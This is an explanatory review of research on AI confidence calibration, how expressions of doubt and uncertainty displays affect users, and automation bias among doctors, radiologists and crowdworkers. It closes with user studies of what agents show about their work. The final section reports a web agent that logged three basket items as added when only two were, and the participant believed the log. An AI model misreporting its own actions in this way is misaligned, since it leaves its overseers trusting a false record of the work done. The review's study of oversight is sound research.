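### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration error measures how far a system's confidence is from its real accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

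calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Discrimination means telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

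The three invented systems below each answer 100 questions and get 65 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 60% on 50 answers (25 right) | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| B | 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% on the 65 right answers, 50% on the 35 wrong ones | 0.435 | 1 |

For system A, the calibration error is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users choose which answers to check. System C's percentages are badly wrong, but they perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. A designer could fix C by relabelling its two scores, but relabelling would not help B.

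Discrimination also determines how much users gain when a system declines to answer. If A declined whenever its confidence was 60%, its users would avoid 25 wrong answers but lose 25 right ones.

### How well current models' confidence tracks their errors

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence for an answer was buried, it stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. The published accuracy figures imply that 22 of those 118 answers were wrong, as were four of the other five. A warning on every answer with less than 90% confidence would have caught only four of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence scores. Its confidence was close to its accuracy on the easier version and slightly too high when the evidence was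 buried.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, on a task of filling gaps in proofs. Most models tested were far too confident when they gave their highest confidence rating, so a system that accepted only answers with that rating would still pass on many errors. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with a calibration error of 0.008 at that rating. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of only 41%, so a model can often be wrong and still estimate its chances of being right fairly well.

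*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a system that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. A confidence display that works with a company's largest model could therefore mislead users of its smallest model.

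The benchmark also included unknowable questions. On these questions, the high-performing models defaulted to a 25% "I don't know" confidence rating, although far more than a quarter of their guesses were right. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but a system that declined to answer at that rating would have withheld many correct guesses.

A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13. On the remaining 87, the model's forecasts had an AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

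These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also concern numerical confidence, which chatbots don't usually display. Words such as "may" and "probably" could be better or worse signs of error than those numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found models' verbal expressions of confidence and doubt to be poorly calibrated. Huang and colleagues' audit also found that AI Overviews contain few hedging words.

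### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's answers and explanations convey its confidence to readers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares those estimates with the model's own probabilities.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
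|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

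With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also rated the answers as more reliable than they were, and more reliable than the model's own confidence warranted. That gap was large for the first two models but small for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample. People might overestimate models' accuracy less on everyday questions, which models answer correctly more often.

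In a second round, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is not a meaningful difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long, convincing explanations because people prefer them, but did not test this.

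The "matched" rows in the table come from a simulation. Participants saw each kind of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably overstates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for AUC, still better than with ordinary explanations.

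Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI. Participants followed the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### Putting doubt into words

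Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this rate for answers introduced by different phrases. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

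Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. In two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

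| | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Intention to trust and use the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence, and increased their accuracy, compared with no expressed doubt. Impersonal doubt had no significant effect on any of these. Kim and colleagues conclude that perspective matters, but the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of doubt was not significant. The two differed most clearly in people's intention to trust and use the system.

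The accuracy gain is surprising because the researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right about 76% of the time on answers with doubt and 74% on answers without it. The gain over the AI that never expressed doubt therefore seems to have come mostly from people being warier of the AI's answers in general. This wariness helped in the experiment because the AI was wrong on half the questions, while people with no AI got about three-quarters right.

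In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Sohn and colleagues found a larger increase in source checking, but it came from only six people. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that draws on Kim and colleagues' study, recommends expressing doubt in the first person. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

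### Colours, bars and percentages

Villavicencio and colleagues took their questions from the same medical collection as Kim and colleagues, and again let people follow links and search the web. They randomly assigned 192 people to four displays, all with the same text from GPT-4o mini. The first showed no uncertainty. The second had a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth shaded uncertain words red.

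| | No display | Whole-answer bar | Argument diagram | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, although it was wrong half the time. The bar and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers.

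The diagram also discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no display. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. If so, it was a poor substitute, because it did not make them better at spotting errors. The uncertainty scores may explain this. The researchers adjusted the scores to improve their calibration, but deliberately did not choose answers for their good scores, because current methods are often overconfident about wrong answers.

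Readers may also misunderstand a percentage. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence score to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Someone who read "85% confident" that way on an answer about sertraline might be less careful than if the answer had no score.

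Warren and colleagues' large experiment compared percentages (85% or 30%), worded statements and labels such as "high confidence". As in Kim and colleagues' study, the signal did not depend on whether the answer was right. People rated answers with a high-confidence signal as only slightly more accurate (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). After they learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points with a high-confidence signal and 0.41 with a low-confidence one. They judged a single screenshot and made no decision based on it, so these ratings don't show whether the signals would change what people do.

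### A traffic light for doctors

A randomised trial tested whether a similar signal could improve doctors' reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI use each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

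The trial compared ordinary recommendations with the same recommendations plus a two-part nudge. Doctors in the nudge group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. They also saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, orange or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three models made by different companies.

The trial's registration, as listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, names the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was to be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if the average was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the benchmark were 80% and the models gave ratings of 90%, 80% and 55%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

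Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The planned scoring covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large.

The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The benchmark figure might have made doctors more careful with every recommendation, or the lights might have directed them to the flawed ones. A trial with four groups (neither part, each part alone and both) could separate these effects.

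The lights might also work less well in a clinic. Other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake a model makes on its own, especially if they tend to make the same mistake. One of the three raters was from the same model family as the system it rated. Half the recommendations were flawed, so extra caution was more valuable than it would be with a system that is usually right.

### Why the results seem to conflict

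Showing uncertainty lowered trust in some experiments and improved decisions in others. The table lists what each experiment measured and how closely the displayed uncertainty matched the AI's errors.

| Study and display | Link between signal and errors | Trust or confidence in the AI | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral, coloured claims | Orange marked conflicting or missing evidence | Lower | Not measured |
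| Spatharioti and colleagues, coloured numbers | Close, by design | No significant change | Higher |
| Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt | None, by design | Lower | Higher |
| Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording | Moderate | Closer to the AI's real accuracy | No improvement |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, three displays | Answers not selected for the quality of their scores | No significant change | No significant change |

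Part of the conflict between the results disappears when trust and accuracy are considered separately. Lower trust is an improvement when an answer is wrong, so researchers who measure only average trust can't tell a useful warning from a harmful one. The quality of the signal explains more of the conflict, since participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment made better choices when the red marks fell mostly on real errors.

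Random expressions of doubt helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study, while informative wording did not help those in Steyvers and colleagues' study, so the quality of the signal can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web instead of following the AI and do better than it, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly had only their own guesses.

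Random doubt also has a cost, because it makes people reject good answers. In Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures, first-person doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points on answers the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on answers it got right. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, doubt on an answer helps on average only when:

8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

Random first-person doubt improves users' accuracy overall only when more than about 26% of the system's answers are wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. Impersonal doubt had larger effects in both directions, raising accuracy by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong and lowering it by 11.7 points when the answer was right. If one answer in ten were wrong, random first-person doubt would lower accuracy by about two points and impersonal doubt by about nine. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a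 standard caution on every answer could do more harm than good once a system is usually right, and that more accurate systems need more selective warnings.

It is unclear why results for coloured text differ. Shading uncertain words increased agreement with the AI in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, while orange highlighting lowered trust in Li and Aral's. Readers may take unshaded words as confirmed, but nobody has tested this. Another unexplained difference is that Kim and colleagues' participants gained from a random phrase, while Villavicencio and colleagues' participants gained nothing from displays of the model's uncertainty. Both groups had similar questions and were equally free to search. A plain "I'm not sure" may be easier to act on than a bar or a diagram, or Villavicencio and colleagues' smaller experiment may have missed a modest benefit.

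All of these experiments tested people in a single session. A display that works for eight questions might lose its effect after several weeks of use, just as people start to ignore an alarm that is often false. Researchers also need to test how users respond when a chatbot declines to answer. Users might check elsewhere, reword the question until they get an answer, or switch to a chatbot that declines less often.

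## Studies of doctors and other professionals given wrong advice

Most participants in the experiments on uncertainty were laypeople, who often had only a guess to compare with the AI's answer. Doctors and other professionals can often reach the right answer alone, so bad advice can lead them to abandon a correct answer.

To measure the effect of wrong advice, researchers ask experts to judge a set of cases with an AI's advice, some of it wrong, and compare their accuracy. For example, they might ask pharmacists which of ten products are safe to take with sertraline, and include AI advice that wrongly lists St John's wort as safe.

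Pharmacists who see wrong advice will usually do worse than pharmacists who see right advice, but part of that gap comes from the help the right advice gave. Comparing them with pharmacists who get no advice measures only the harm. Some researchers, such as Schemmer and colleagues, instead record each expert's own answer before showing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues used answering first as one of their forcing designs, so this method may make experts look more careful than they are at work.

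### Doctors trained to use AI

Qazi and colleagues, who tested the traffic-light display, ran an earlier trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They describe it in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

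Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

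| Average over all six cases | No planted errors | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

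The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse reasoning than right advice. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how the doctors would have done on their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore can't show whether the course helped.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

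In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the errors arose in the assistant's own answers and were not planted by the researchers. The assistant, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searched clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and cited passages for its answers. It wrote them with Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

The participants were 46 doctors who worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

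Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published totals also make it possible to work out the following breakdown:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
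| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The second row gives a RAIR of 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and the third gives an RSR of 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. The remaining 17 cases in the third row are harmful changes made after wrong advice. In the other six of the 23 harmful changes, doctors gave up a right answer that CORA had also chosen, perhaps because the cited passages did not seem to support that answer.

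CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors using CORA scored lower, so they did not meet Schemmer and colleagues' stricter test, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either one alone. They lost far more right answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by following bad advice (17).

How the doctors responded to advice depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it:

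| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Most readers of AI answers don't check the sources, but this study required the doctors to judge every passage, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the doctors could not reliably distinguish a passage that was merely about the right disease or drug from one that established the answer.

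It was reasonable for doctors to give weight to apparent support, though. On 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% when they did not. The table shows a similar pattern in cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 121 of 144 such cases with apparent support (84%) and 50 of 75 without it (67%). Yet in the cases without apparent support, the doctors mostly kept their own answers.

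Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that resistance to a wrong answer "fell from 92% to 34.8%" when the answer appeared to have support. That wording suggests that the citations caused the drop. The study can't establish this, because the doctors rated support themselves and the researchers did not randomise it. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, and the questions with misleading passages may have been harder. The groups were also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 100% for the 92% (23 of 25) and 17% to 53% for the 34.8% (8 of 23). The gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain.

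Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate cause from correlation. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, or with no passages. Another group could answer each question twice without AI, because some of the 11.8-point gain may come from having a second look. CORA's accuracy may also be lower in practice, since the researchers used only questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original collection.

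### Mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much steeper fall. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting them. The researchers also chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

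| Radiologists' experience | Right category, right suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

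These falls of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without the AI. A radiologist working alone would presumably have scored between the two columns.

In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made in the flight simulator. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time with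 the AI. The study was small, and the researchers chose an unusually high proportion of cases that the AI got wrong.

Doctors may follow bad advice from people as readily as bad advice from AI. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to a source that seems competent.

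### Why a rate of 7% is not comparable

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report a far lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task, this time seeing a working AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

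The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change was right in 29 of these assessments and wrong in 38 (7% of the 560).

That denominator includes every assessment, even those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so nobody could have made this kind of error on many of them. RSR uses only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong. The choice makes an enormous difference, as the CORA results show when counted in the same ways:

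| Share of cases in which wrong advice replaced a right answer | CORA | Pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Out of cases with a right expert and wrong advice | 17 of 48 (35%) | Not reported |
| Out of all cases with wrong advice | 17 of 92 (18%) | Not reported |
| Out of all cases | 17 of 736 (2%) | 38 of 560 (7%) |

On the only measure available for both, the pathologists' rate was about three times that of the dermatologists. The pathology AI may have been wrong more often, giving the pathologists more chances to follow wrong advice, so the difference doesn't show that they are more easily misled. Rosbach and colleagues compare their figure with a range of 6% to 11% from an earlier review of other medical specialties and call the similarity a sign of robustness. But a rate calculated this way depends on how often the AI and the experts are right, so very different behaviour can produce similar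 rates.

The wrong changes outnumbered the right ones, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. Their average error without a countdown, for instance, fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A slightly more accurate estimate doesn't help if it ends up on the wrong side of the line. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation, because an expert who says 24% one week might say 26% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

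Experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their mistakes in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the true percentage instead of 19.4. The researchers estimated that, when experts' own first estimates were the same, an AI estimate 10 points higher raised their final answer by 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

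### Checking an AI's data

Companies also pay people to correct an AI's work, for example when it extracts data from documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on this, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), as evidence of automation bias. The researchers asked 2,784 people on a crowdworking site to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which were wrong.

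Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures. As the *International AI Safety Report* notes, this extra effort made people less likely to correct the AI. But it also made them less likely to reject figures that were right. Participants who had to type corrections were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for those who did not, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

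Knowledge mattered more. People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no detectable effect. Money did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, where anyone could see when a route went through a wall, but it may not help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

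Dratsch and colleagues began their own study with correct suggestions to build trust, but in this experiment it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. People who had reported favourable views of AI at least a week earlier accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Everyone saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more accurate without them.

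Crowdworkers might also be a poor guide to how professionals behave in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work, while most of the nine used crowdworkers or tasks in which the participants had no stake. When experts did show the bias on their usual kind of task, the evidence for it was much weaker. The trials of doctors and radiologists above are exceptions, but their participants' decisions did not affect real patients.

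Like the screening readers, experts in an older experiment did less well when the system failed to point something out, an effect that counting accepted errors would miss. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled passages of text with or without automated suggestions. The median expert accepted only 17% of the wrong labels. But when a label was needed and the system had not suggested one, experts using the system added it for 58% of passages, compared with 74% for experts working without it.

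### Whether following usually reliable advice is a bias

A doctor who always followed CORA would have had an RSR of zero but scored 87.5%, better than the 82.6% the doctors scored using their judgment. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a little less weight than their own, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the rational weight for independent advice at about half. By that standard, the pathologists' reliance on the AI was about right, although it led to 38 errors.

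Many doctors use AI advice too little. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have prompted the model badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

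Following reliable advice is clearly a mistake when the person ignores better evidence. Skitka's students, for example, had no good reason to believe the aid over gauges they knew to be accurate. A doctor reading a written case has nothing as certain as a gauge, so the doctor's error can be called "bias" only if the case or the cited passage contained enough to show that the advice was wrong. Few of these studies test that separately.

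Average accuracy is also an incomplete standard for medicine. It counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each, but missing a melanoma is more dangerous, so a doctor might rightly demand stronger evidence before ruling one out. Hospitals also keep a doctor in charge partly to catch the AI's mistakes, and a doctor who follows every recommendation catches none of them, even if their average accuracy is good.

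The share of wrong advice strongly affects whether AI assistance looks helpful or harmful. Half the recommendations were wrong for one group in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, as in their later traffic-light trial, and 30% were wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. When it was right, the doctors' accuracy rose by 16.1 points, and when it was wrong, it fell by 18.5. If w is the share of advice that is wrong and doctors respond in the same way whatever that share is:

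change in accuracy = 16.1 × (1 − w) − 18.5 × w

At CORA's real error rate, this gives the observed gain of 11.8 points. If half its answers had been wrong, the same doctors would have done about one point worse than without it. The gain would fall to zero at an error rate of about 47%.

Doctors probably respond differently depending on how often the advice is wrong. People who see frequent errors may become suspicious, while people who see very few may stop checking, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention implies. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore overstate the total harm but understate the chance that a doctor will miss any particular error in practice. Researchers could test this by mixing the same few wrong recommendations with different numbers of correct ones.

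Trials in real clinics include AI errors at the rate they normally occur. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cleared healthy women just as accurately. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but it helped them find a larger number of others. The result comes from one screening programme and one specialised system, and may not hold for a chatbot that gives a diagnosis in fluent prose.

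### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow the output automatically or too readily (European Commission, *Article 14*). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include most medical devices that use AI. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness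 alone may also achieve little. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

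## User studies of what agents show about their work

The doctors in the trials above judged one recommendation at a time, but someone who hands a task to an agent receives a result that depends on dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong. Most research on whether an agent's trace helps people find these mistakes consists of small usability studies.

### What an agent displays

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser, shows users most of the kinds of information that current agents show. It starts with a plan that the user can edit. As it works, it lists each action, summarises groups of actions, saves screenshots and shows the live browser. It asks for approval before any action that can't be undone, and ends with an answer.

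Approval requests differ in how much they explain. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, shows the raw command by default, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. Some other systems add an explanation of the risk. Even a programmer may learn little from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For example, approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

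A trace lists what the agent did, so it usually leaves out pages the agent never opened, searches that found nothing, and assumptions it made without asking. An agent buying a sleep supplement to take with sertraline might list every shop page it visited without mentioning that it never looked for interaction warnings. The list also wouldn't show whether a product's position on the page influenced the choice.

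### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
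| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant asked for two extra items. The agent logged three items as added, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year:

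saving = 4 × cost of one day's tickets − cost of the passes

In an example with invented prices, a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the older child, the younger child enters free, and the passes cost $250. The saving is 4 × $110 − $250 = $190. If the agent can't find the older child's price and guesses $20, the answer becomes $150. If the family qualifies for a 20% local residents' discount on day tickets, the true saving is $102. All three calculations use correct arithmetic and the same sensible steps, so a user who checks only those would accept any of them.

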